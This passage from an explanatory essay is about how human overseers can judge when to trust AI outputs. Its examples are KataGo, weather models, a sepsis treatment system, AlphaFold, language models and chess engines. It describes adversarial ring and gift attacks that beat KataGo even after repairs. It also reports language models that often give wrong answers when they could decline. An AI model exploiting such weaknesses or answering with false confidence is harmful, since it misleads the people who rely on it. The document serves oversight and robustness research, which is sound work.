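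KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups. For example, it might add up liberties by passing a count from stone to stone, and so count the same liberties twice when the stones form a ring. Training did little to correct this weakness, because rings are normally very rare and KataGo never faced an opponent in self-play that built them on purpose. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

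An overseer who knew about the rings could therefore have saved KataGo from many losses, even with very little skill at Go. The overseer would have had to limit overrides to the rings, because nearly every override elsewhere on the board would have lost points.

### What happened when developers repaired it

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings in them, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary from winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the repaired networks. One of them won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 search steps. At 65,536 steps, the same attack won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. Wu added positions from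 the new attacks to the training data, but another new adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.

The team tried two defences of its own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, in case the old design caused the vulnerability.

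| Defence | Search steps per move | Win rate of a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| More practice positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attacks differ from the old one in the ring's size and location and in the shape of the stones inside it. Humans find these differences slight and the defence just as easy. The programs had learned to handle the rings they practised on, but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack", which uses no ring. KataGo gives its opponent two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps of search, though it did less well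 against deeper search.

An overseer who hears that the developer has fixed a known failure should conclude little more than that the old attack no longer works. The nine-round defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against, so it would have scored excellently on a test of known attacks.

Repair did make attacks harder. One new attack on the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The KataGo project has released more networks since, the latest in April 2026. Their strength in ordinary games is poor evidence of how well they handle rings, since the May 2024 network was also stronger than its predecessor and still lost most of its games to a new attack.

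### Hurricanes missing from the training data

A system can meet an off-distribution case without being attacked. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, in which the strongest storms are rare. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training data contains no such storms. They use "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data.

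Researchers trained a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, once with all the data and once without any moment when a tropical storm was at roughly Category 3 or above. That removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version with every strong storm kept and the same amount of other data removed at random. They then had each version forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

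Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical example. Its winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day. The full and control versions forecast the strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their runs reached Category 5. In every run of the version without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly to about Category 3. A forecaster looking at those runs would have seen a plausible, moderate hurricane and no sign that the forecasts were unreliable.

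Average scores did not reveal the problem either. All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker storms. The version without strong storms was also about as good as the full one at predicting where the Category 5 storms would go, probably because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. So a case can be familiar for one question and off-distribution for another, and an overseer could have trusted this model's forecast of Lee's track while rejecting its forecast of Lee's strength.

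*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) evaluated the AI model Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than them on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

An overseer who searches the training data for precedents should look for cases with the same cause, and should not rely on one matching measurement. The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. These did not help the model forecast strong tropical storms, because storms outside the tropics draw their energy from a different process and their winds relate to pressure differently. Tropical storms in another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the Western Pacific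 only, the model could still forecast some intense ones there, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Useful precedents may therefore come from places the overseer has never worked in.

Checking the forecasts against physics would not have exposed the bad ones. Near the centre of a real hurricane, above the lowest layer of air, wind and pressure stay in a known balance. The bad forecasts violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but the full version's much more accurate forecasts violated it about as badly.

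The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. The team expected other models to have the same limit but could not show it, so the result does not establish how good AI hurricane forecasts are in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and reports that the operational ones improve on earlier forecasts in several respects.

### Counting the patients who received the treatment

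The hurricane forecasts looked ordinary even though the storms were unusual. The AI Clinician, a system for recommending sepsis treatment that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, presents the opposite problem. Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for a given patient.

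The developers used the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that they divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 patient states. The system then chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, looking for those that led to 90-day survival. According to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, and survival was highest among patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations.

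To judge such a recommendation, an overseer can find past decisions about patients in a similar condition and count those in which doctors gave about the recommended dose. The overseer can then count how many separate patients these decisions involve, since one patient can account for dozens.

Even a large dataset may contain few precedents for a particular patient. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used records containing 984,269 decision points. At 118,869 of these the patient had high blood pressure, and at 2,986 of those, or 2.5%, the doctors gave the maximum dose of vasopressor anyway. But some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure, and a dose that suited them is little evidence that it would suit anyone else. If only one in a hundred of the 2,986 precedents resembles the current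 patient, about 30 are left.

The AI Clinician's data are sparse in the same way. Its 750 states and 25 dose combinations make 18,750 pairs, more than the number of patients. The decisions are also unevenly spread across those pairs. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, so only about 15% of decisions cover all the doses above zero, at every level of fluid. When the system recommends more vasopressor than usual, it is relying on the part of the data with the fewest precedents.

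A survival rate based on so few patients is as uncertain as a system's short record on surprising outputs. If 14 of 20 similar patients survived, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

The problem gets worse when the system recommends a whole course of treatment. Suppose the doctor chooses a dose every four hours and has a one in ten chance of matching the recommended dose each time, independently of earlier decisions. Over five decisions, one patient in 100,000 would receive the full recommended course, so among 17,083 patients there would probably be none. A common way to estimate the value of a new treatment policy from old records is to give extra weight to patients whose treatment happened to match it. Here, one matching patient would count as 100,000, and the estimate would depend on whether that patient lived. If doses matched half the time, about 530 patients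 would have received the full course.

Even a large count can mislead, because doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who die more often whatever the dose. This could also produce the pattern that seemed to support the AI Clinician. If its recommendations were close to what moderately ill patients usually get, patients who received far more would mostly be the sickest, and survival would be best near the recommended dose even if the recommendations had no special merit. The developers' data included many measurements of how ill each patient was, which reduces the problem, but could not include everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

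Critics have focused on this difficulty. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write that learned treatment policies for sepsis face a "severe evaluation challenge", because too little is known about the disease to say which treatments are good. A narrow error range does not remove this difficulty. When Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy from 2,000 resamplings of the records, the middle half of the estimates ran from 99.5 to 99.5, against about 0 for the doctors' own policy. Resampling shows how much the estimate depends on which patients are in the records, but not what would have happened if patients had received a dose they were never given.

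The unusual doses were not necessarily dangerous. The same study had experts define four clearly hazardous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. The doctors had made one of these at 21,489 decision points, and the AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079, about 7% fewer. After the team retrained it with penalties for such decisions, the number fell to 18,929. The team included people who had built the system, and they describe the original version as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it was. Their test suggests only that the system's departures from habit did not make these four errors more common overall. A trial would be needed to show whether its other departures would save lives.

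### How doctors responded to unsafe doses

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. For each one, they prescribed doses, saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Two of the six were unsafe, meaning they contained extreme doses.

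The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure was 92% counting those who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse, following a script, argued for the unsafe dose, only 5% changed their minds.

These results are encouraging for obvious errors, but they depend on how common errors are. A third of the recommendations in the study were unsafe, and about 59% of the stops were justified. If only one recommendation in a hundred were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, about 97% of their stops would block a safe recommendation. Doctors might well become more lenient with a system that was so rarely wrong, but they could then miss more of its errors.

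The study recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but when a recommendation was unsafe they didn't look more at the patient's chart or monitor. They had just examined the patient, so this was not necessarily careless. But it suggests that they were judging whether the dose was strange, not whether something about the patient might explain it. That was enough in this study, because every extreme dose was wrong by design. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the doctors would have recognised an extreme dose that was right.

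### Unusual inputs and unusual outputs

An overseer tends to notice strange outputs, but a system's unreliability more often comes from strange inputs. Either can occur without the other, so each needs its own check.

| | Ordinary output | Unusual output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | FourCastNet, trained on all storms, forecasts a weak hurricane. Follow it and check a random sample of such forecasts later. | AlphaGo plays move 37 from an ordinary early position. Hold if there is time, rule out a malfunction or a different objective, and check the move on its merits. Surprise alone is not enough to override. |
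| **Unusual input** | FourCastNet, trained without strong storms, starts from one and forecasts that it will weaken. Don't be reassured by the ordinary forecast; use a method that does not depend on the missing data. | An opponent builds a strange position and KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. Override if there is a sound alternative, otherwise hold, and treat the next outputs as suspect. |

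The lower left cell is the easiest to overlook because nothing surprises the overseer. The ring attack mostly belongs there, since KataGo keeps playing normal-looking moves elsewhere while the ring is in danger. A rule that sends only surprising outputs to a human would miss these failures, so some reviews have to start from the input.

Checking the input can also miss a case that starts out familiar and then becomes unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues also started forecasts one day before each storm passed the highest strength in the model's training data. The forecast storms strengthened for about a day and then levelled off near that limit, while the real storms kept strengthening. A check on a storm's strength at the start would have found nothing unusual. The overseer would have had to ask where the situation could lead and whether the system's training had included such an outcome.

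### Questions about coverage and about who chose the case

On coverage, the overseer can ask the following, preferably of whoever holds the training and test data:

- How many past cases share the features that matter here, and how many separate patients, storms or games do they come from? The overseer's own memory is a poor substitute, since a case that is new to them may be common in the data.
- In how many of those cases did someone take the recommended action, and do we know what happened afterwards?
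- Do the precedents share a cause with this case, or only a measurement?
- Could this case end in an outcome outside anything in the data, even if it looks normal now?
- Does the system's good record come from cases like this one, or only from an average that includes very few of them?

If the answers are bad, the overseer has grounds to put the system's decision on hold. To override it, the overseer's own judgement must also be more reliable than the system's on the unfamiliar case, as a human Go player's can be with ring-shaped groups of stones. A doctor has no such advantage if the condition is as new to them as it is to the system.

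The counts mean little if someone picked the case to make the system fail. Rings are normally very rare, but the adversary produced them consistently, so a KataGo overseer who relied on the usual frequency would have been wrong in almost every game. An overseer can ask who would gain from an error and whether they could have practised on a copy of the system. Wang and colleagues only had to be able to run KataGo's network, and Pelrine beat a program that the team did not control after studying recorded games against another version.

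The other party's behaviour may also reveal an attempt to exploit the system. The adversary played poor, nonstandard moves from the start, and within ten moves KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. Weak opponents also play this way, so such moves aren't proof on their own. They are more suspicious if the opponent has a record of beating strong programs, or if the same rare feature keeps appearing. After one strange defeat, an overseer should expect the next opponent to try the same thing, because a system that isn't being updated will repeat the mistake.

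The cases a system receives can be unrepresentative even when nobody is trying to fool it. If colleagues send it only the cases they could not solve themselves, it will be less accurate on those than on ordinary cases. But a strange case should not automatically trigger an override, because an opponent who knows that it does can make a harmless case look strange and get the overseer to replace a good decision with a worse one.

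## Reading the system's own confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output. When an output is surprising, an overseer may find the score more useful than the system's track record, because it applies to that particular output. How much weight the score deserves depends on what it estimates and whether anyone has checked it against the ground truth in similar cases.

### What calibration does and does not guarantee

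Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. To measure it, one sorts past outputs by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 two-way choices, and its overseer is right 80% of the time at every level of the system's confidence. Suppose also that, within each level, the overseer's errors are independent of the system's.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | System right | Overseer disagrees | System right when they disagree |
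|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 138 | 114 (83%) |
| 80% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 96 | 48 (50%) |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 44 | 12 (27%) |

If a perfectly calibrated system gives an answer with 95% confidence, and an overseer who is right 80% of the time chooses the other answer, the system is right only 83% of the time. The 95% is the system's accuracy across all outputs at that confidence level, including those the overseer agrees with, and the overseer's disagreement is further evidence that this one is wrong.

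The confidence score is still valuable. Without it, the overseer should follow the system in all 278 disagreements, since the system is right in 174 of them. The score lets the overseer override the system at the 60% level, where the overseer is right 32 times and the system 12 times, for a gain of 20 correct answers per thousand. The gain will usually be smaller in practice, because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for the overseer too.

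A calibrated confidence score is useful only if it also separates the likely errors from the rest. This system is right 87% of the time overall, so it would be perfectly calibrated even if it stated 87% confidence for every output, but the overseer could not then tell which outputs to doubt.

Good calibration over all cases can hide bad calibration on off-distribution ones. Suppose 12 of the 600 outputs to which the system assigns 95% confidence are off-distribution, and it gets only 7 of them right. If it gets 563 of the other 588 right, or 95.7%, its accuracy on the whole group is exactly 95%, and a calibration test on that group would not reveal the problem.

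### What AlphaFold's two scores estimate

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, gives detailed confidence scores that experimenters can check. It takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein's chain, which biologists call residues, and predicts where the atoms lie in space.

AlphaFold's confidence score for each residue, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is a prediction of another score, the local distance difference test, which can be calculated only when the true structure is known. That test takes the distances between a residue and its neighbours within 15 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). It finds the share of these distances that the predicted structure gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. AlphaFold learned to predict this score in training, where the true structures were available for comparison. Users treat a pLDDT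 above 90 as very high confidence and one of 70 or more as at least moderate.

A pLDDT score estimates how well the prediction reproduces a residue's surroundings, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that the residue has a 90% chance of being in the right place. An overseer who wants that probability has to get it by comparing predictions with experiments.

A residue can also be placed correctly relative to its neighbors but wrongly relative to a distant part of the protein. AlphaFold's second score, the predicted aligned error, covers this. For each pair of residues, it estimates how many ångströms off the second would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up at the first. Many proteins consist of compact units, called domains, joined by linkers. If the predicted error is low within each domain but high between them, a user can rely on the shape of each domain but not on how the domains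 are arranged.

One such error occurred in CASP14, the 2020 round of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in which research groups predict structures that experimenters have not yet made public. The target was a two-domain part of an enzyme from the virus AR9. According to *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, AlphaFold predicted both domains very accurately but got the linker between them wrong, so the domains were oriented wrongly relative to each other. Fitting the model to the experimental data easily fixed the problem.

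### How the scores compare with crystal data

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures determined by X-ray crystallography. This method produces a map of the electron density in a crystal, and experimenters fit a model of the atoms to the map and deposit it in a public database. The team measured how far each residue's predicted central atom lay from its position in the deposited model. Because a protein's shape varies somewhat with how its molecules pack together, the team made the same comparison between crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

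| Comparison | Median difference | Share differing by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is informative, since errors grow with each step down in confidence. But even at very high confidence, the predictions differ from the crystal structure about twice as much as two crystal forms differ from each other. Most errors are small but a few are very large, so a typical error is a poor guide to the worst ones.

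About two thirds of the errors larger than 2 Å were in residues with a confidence score (pLDDT) above 90. These residues made up 86% of the sample, and a tenth of them had errors that large. An overseer who checked only the residues below 90 would have missed those errors. The share would be different for human proteins in general, where only 36% of residues score above 90.

All of this is consistent with DeepMind's validation of AlphaFold during development. DeepMind found that pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high, and that it correlated with the actual score at about 0.76. With a correlation like that, a score can be right on average and still be far off for many individual residues.

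Whether an error matters depends on the use. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that an error of about 1 Å hardly affects a comparison of distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å, but could spoil a study of how a drug fits into a protein. Drug designers also need the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain. Among residues with a pLDDT of 70 or more, 20% of side chains had a different shape from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data. Between crystal forms, the figures were 6% and 2%. Among residues that the experimenters had singled out in their publications, 53 of 733 were incompatible, also 7%.

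AlphaFold's input also leaves out bound molecules, chemical modifications of the protein and the conditions around it. A biologist who knows that a protein changes shape when it binds a metal has information that AlphaFold lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and a high pLDDT is no reason to discard it.

### When AlphaFold and the experimenters disagree

Some researchers have argued that AlphaFold may be more accurate than the deposited models in places, because experimenters also have to guess at the structure where the density map is unclear. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this with 102 maps calculated without using the deposited models. They used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited models still fitted much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. Correcting the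 predictions for overall distortion raised their correlation only to 0.67.

In one protein, AlphaFold placed a stretch of six residues with very high confidence where it did not match the map, while the experimenters' model matched closely. In a less clear case, the prediction did not match the map at two residues, but the map itself had a break there, which suggests that the chain takes more than one shape. AlphaFold may have predicted one of the less common shapes.

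The experimenters are not always right, though. After CASP14, the organisers gave AlphaFold's models to groups that were still struggling with their structures. Kryshtafovych, Moult and Albrecht (2021) report in *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-EM structure determination* that the models helped solve four targets and improve the structure of another that was already solved. The improvements included corrections to local features. If the experimenters had treated their finished structure as final, they would have kept the flaw.

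Crystallographers can settle disputes between a predicted structure and an experimental one by checking both against the original measurements. A confident prediction that contradicts a finished structure is a good reason to return to the data, even though the experimental model usually fits better.

They also use the scores to weight the parts of a prediction differently instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. X-ray measurements lack part of the information needed to calculate a density map, and one way to recover it is to start from a model that closely resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold's predictions worked after every model based on known structures had failed. The main software packages now convert pLDDT into an estimate of how uncertain each atom's position is, so doubtful parts count for less. An overseer can do the same with any output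 that has separate scores for its parts.

### Confidence after the binding site is gone

Newer models predict a protein's structure together with a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four of these models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) would respond to changes that should prevent binding. The researchers started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. All four models placed the ATP correctly or nearly so, and AlphaFold 3 was off by only 0.2 Å.

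The team then altered every residue that touches the ATP, in three ways:

- It changed them all to glycine, which has almost no side chain, and so removed most of what holds the ATP in place. All four models kept the ATP in the same general position.
- It changed them all to phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and push the ATP out. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still left it entirely inside, and the other two moved it but kept it close to the pocket. Several predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.
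- It replaced each residue with one that has dissimilar properties. The models again kept the ATP in the original site, with little change to its position.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorized it. But three of the four behaved the same way with MEK1, a protein bound to a drug-like molecule that was not in the training data. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had not placed this molecule correctly to begin with.

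Confidence scores did little to reveal the problem. The team repeated the alterations on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. When the confidence score was above 80, the model put the molecule within 2 Å of its original position in 78% of cases before the alterations and still in 42% to 52% afterwards, depending on the alteration. The share of answers that stayed the same depended little on the score.

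These models place the molecule somewhere whether or not it binds. A low score is therefore the main sign in the output that binding has become unlikely, and a score that stays high is a serious fault. The team inferred from chemistry that the altered proteins would no longer hold the molecule, but did not confirm this with laboratory measurements. A pocket lined with glycine might still hold it weakly. The phenylalanine test is more convincing because the pocket should have no room left for the molecule.

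The models did respond to some changes. When the team added methyl groups to a sugar so that it would no longer fit its protein, Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first group was added, while AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. Even so, an overseer should not assume that a confidence score validated on natural proteins means anything for heavily altered ones. The overseer can easily test this by changing the input so that the answer ought to become doubtful and seeing whether the score falls.

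### How often language models guess

A language model can express confidence by answering when it could have declined. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how well models make this choice. Its original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and they are told to answer only if confident, since declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

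Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. The rate shows how often a model guesses when it does not know. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

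The rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. A model that knew 99% of the answers and guessed wrong on the rest would have a rate of 100%, but only one answer in a hundred would be wrong. An overseer needs to know how often a model is right when it answers. The overseer can estimate this from the rate and the model's net score, which the firm also publishes and which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

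| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right of the three, but about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with one in 25 for Gemini 4 Argon. So an answer from Argon is better evidence on this kind of question, even though Argon is the weaker model. Claude Opus 5.5 may still be the better choice if someone will check every answer anyway, because it gets more questions right.

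More accurate models do not reliably guess less often. When GPT-6.2 Astra had its 59% rate, only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but guessed on 81% and 64% of the questions they did not get right.

The rate can also change quickly from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, and two months later it was higher again in GPT-6.2 Astra. An overseer who has learned how far to trust one version's answers has to test the next one. The figures apply only to recall of hard facts without search, and a model that can look things up may do much better.

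### When to count confidence as evidence

Low confidence is a stronger reason to check an AI's answer than to override it, because the overseer may do even worse on the same case. Low confidence can also be informative in itself. Many of the human proteins that AlphaFold predicts with low confidence probably contain regions with no fixed shape, and experiments often fail to show a structure in those regions too. A biologist who replaced such a prediction with a definite structure would make it worse.

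High confidence is harder to interpret. When a system detects a problem with an output, its confidence falls, so the errors that remain at high confidence are mostly ones it cannot detect. High confidence should count only where someone has compared it with the ground truth for the same version of the system, the same kind of case and the same question. Terwilliger and colleagues' results, for instance, support trusting the position of a main chain at a pLDDT above 90, but give much less support for trusting the position of a drug in an altered pocket.

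Within that range, the overseer can replace the system's stated confidence with its observed accuracy. If outputs at 99% confidence have been right 90% of the time, the overseer should treat 99% as 90%, then adjust for their own disagreement as in the first table.

Validating very high confidence takes a lot of evidence. If a system has made no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so supporting a claim of 99% takes about 300 cases without an error. Few overseers will ever have such a record for surprising outputs. If an overseer has checked 40 surprising outputs and all were correct, the error rate on such outputs could still be as high as about 7%.

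### Whether the path of confidence adds information

Some systems update their confidence as a case develops. If the latest estimate is calibrated and makes full use of what the system knows, including its own earlier estimates, then its earlier rises and falls tell an overseer nothing more about whether the system is right. An answer whose estimate fell from 90% to 70% has the same 70% chance of being right as one whose estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

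The path can, however, show that an estimate is badly calibrated. If a well-calibrated program estimates its chance of winning at 99%, that estimate should later fall to 50% or lower in at most 2% of games, because the program should lose at least half of the games in which this happens but only 1% of games overall. In the ring games, KataGo's estimates repeatedly collapsed from above 99%. An overseer who saw this in three games out of twenty would have good reason to stop relying on the estimate.

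A fall from 70% is much less remarkable, because by the same reasoning a calibrated estimate of 70% can drop to 20% or lower in up to 37.5% of cases. The belated fall in AlphaGo's estimate from about 70% in game 4 was therefore not suspicious in itself.

Frequent swings in the system's confidence can also show that its estimates are bad. If a calibrated estimate starts at p, the squares of its changes up to the final result (counted as 0 or 1) add up to p(1 − p) on average. For an estimate that starts at 70%, that is 0.21. Ten swings of 20 percentage points already add up to 0.4. One such case may be chance, but if the average over many cases that start at 70% is well above 0.21, the system is reacting too strongly to new information.

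An overseer should also ask what caused a change in the system's estimate. A doctor expects an estimate to change when a new blood test arrives. But if the estimate drops sharply when nothing new has happened, or when the system has only spent longer on the same input, the earlier estimate probably missed something that was already there. The overseer should then review the decisions made before the drop, since the error may have occurred several steps earlier.

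## Testing the system's answers against each other

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes show that two answers can't both be right. Suppose a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. No team can win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so the overseer can tell, without knowing how good Argentina is, that at least one of these numbers is wrong.

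*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a similar example and gives the general rule. A consistency check can reveal errors on inputs, such as questions or chess positions, whose correct answers nobody knows. It pairs a relation P among the inputs with a relation Q among the answers, chosen so that whenever P holds, the correct answers must satisfy Q. If P holds and the system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. In the World Cup example, P is that the first event can't happen without the second, and Q is that the first probability is no higher than the second.

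The size of the violation also sets a minimum for the error. The two World Cup forecasts are 10 percentage points apart in the wrong order, so their errors total at least 10 points, and at least one forecast is off by 5 points or more.

### Four checks on a superhuman chess program

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Leela gives each position a value from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win), which estimates the result if both sides play as well as possible. The team let it search 400 steps per position, enough for superhuman play, and ran four checks:

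- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change the evaluation, which already assumes the best play.
- **Swapped sides.** If White and Black exchange positions and the turn passes to the other colour, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Rotated or reflected board.** Without pawns or castling, no rule of chess depends on direction, so turning or reflecting the board should change nothing.

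For the first three checks, the team used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Pawnless positions are rare in those games, so for the last check the team generated 200,000 at random, with four pieces on each side. It applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference.

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
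|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but it seriously contradicted itself in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. An overseer much weaker than Leela could have caught this blunder by playing the move on a copy of the board and asking for a new evaluation.

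More search reduced the contradictions, but slowly. With eight times as many search steps, the share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.1 fell from 2.6% to 0.5%.

Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. The team wrote an algorithm that kept the boards with the largest contradictions, altered them slightly and tested them again. With Leela searching 1,600 steps, 0.05% of random boards had a difference above 0.5, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% of boards in three runs of the algorithm. If an opponent can choose the cases, as KataGo's adversary did, the failure rate on random cases does not predict how often the system will fail.

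### Later tests on chess

The Leela results date from 2023, and later work suggests that some such contradictions are less serious than they look. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated another team's study of Stockfish, the most widely used chess program. That study had found many contradictions when Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead, often in random positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced these contradictions, then tested 21,000 positions from real games at a depth of 20 half-moves. Contradictions larger than about a third of a pawn between a position and its reflection almost disappeared.

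They traced most of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, so the program has explored different lines by the time it stops. In a sample of 200 real positions, the contradictions always ended beyond some search depth. They therefore call the behaviour a feature of the search and not a bug.

If a chess program's evaluation depends on the order of the moves, it is still unreliable at that search depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns, a slight advantage. With the colours exchanged, it put the same side ahead by 2.17, a decisive one. The two evaluations agreed from about depth 25. If a program of this type gives contradictory evaluations, the overseer should let it search longer and ask again before doubting its recommendation.

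A contradiction can also mean that the system has misread its input. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models to evaluate 500 pawnless chess positions before and after a 180-degree rotation of the board. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. In 818 answers, a model rejected a legal rotated position as having more than one king on one side. Five of the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the result may be weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

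Hu and colleagues also show that an overseer has to count missing answers. One model's average inconsistency on rotated boards was calculated from only 32 of the 500 pairs, because in the rest it declined to evaluate a position or reported a forced mate. GPT-5.1 had the worst average, largely because it gave ordinary scores to far more pairs than the other models did.

### Whether inconsistency predicts error

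If two of the system's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the overseer needs to know whether the surprising one is. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of whole systems in forecasting, where the correct answers eventually become known.

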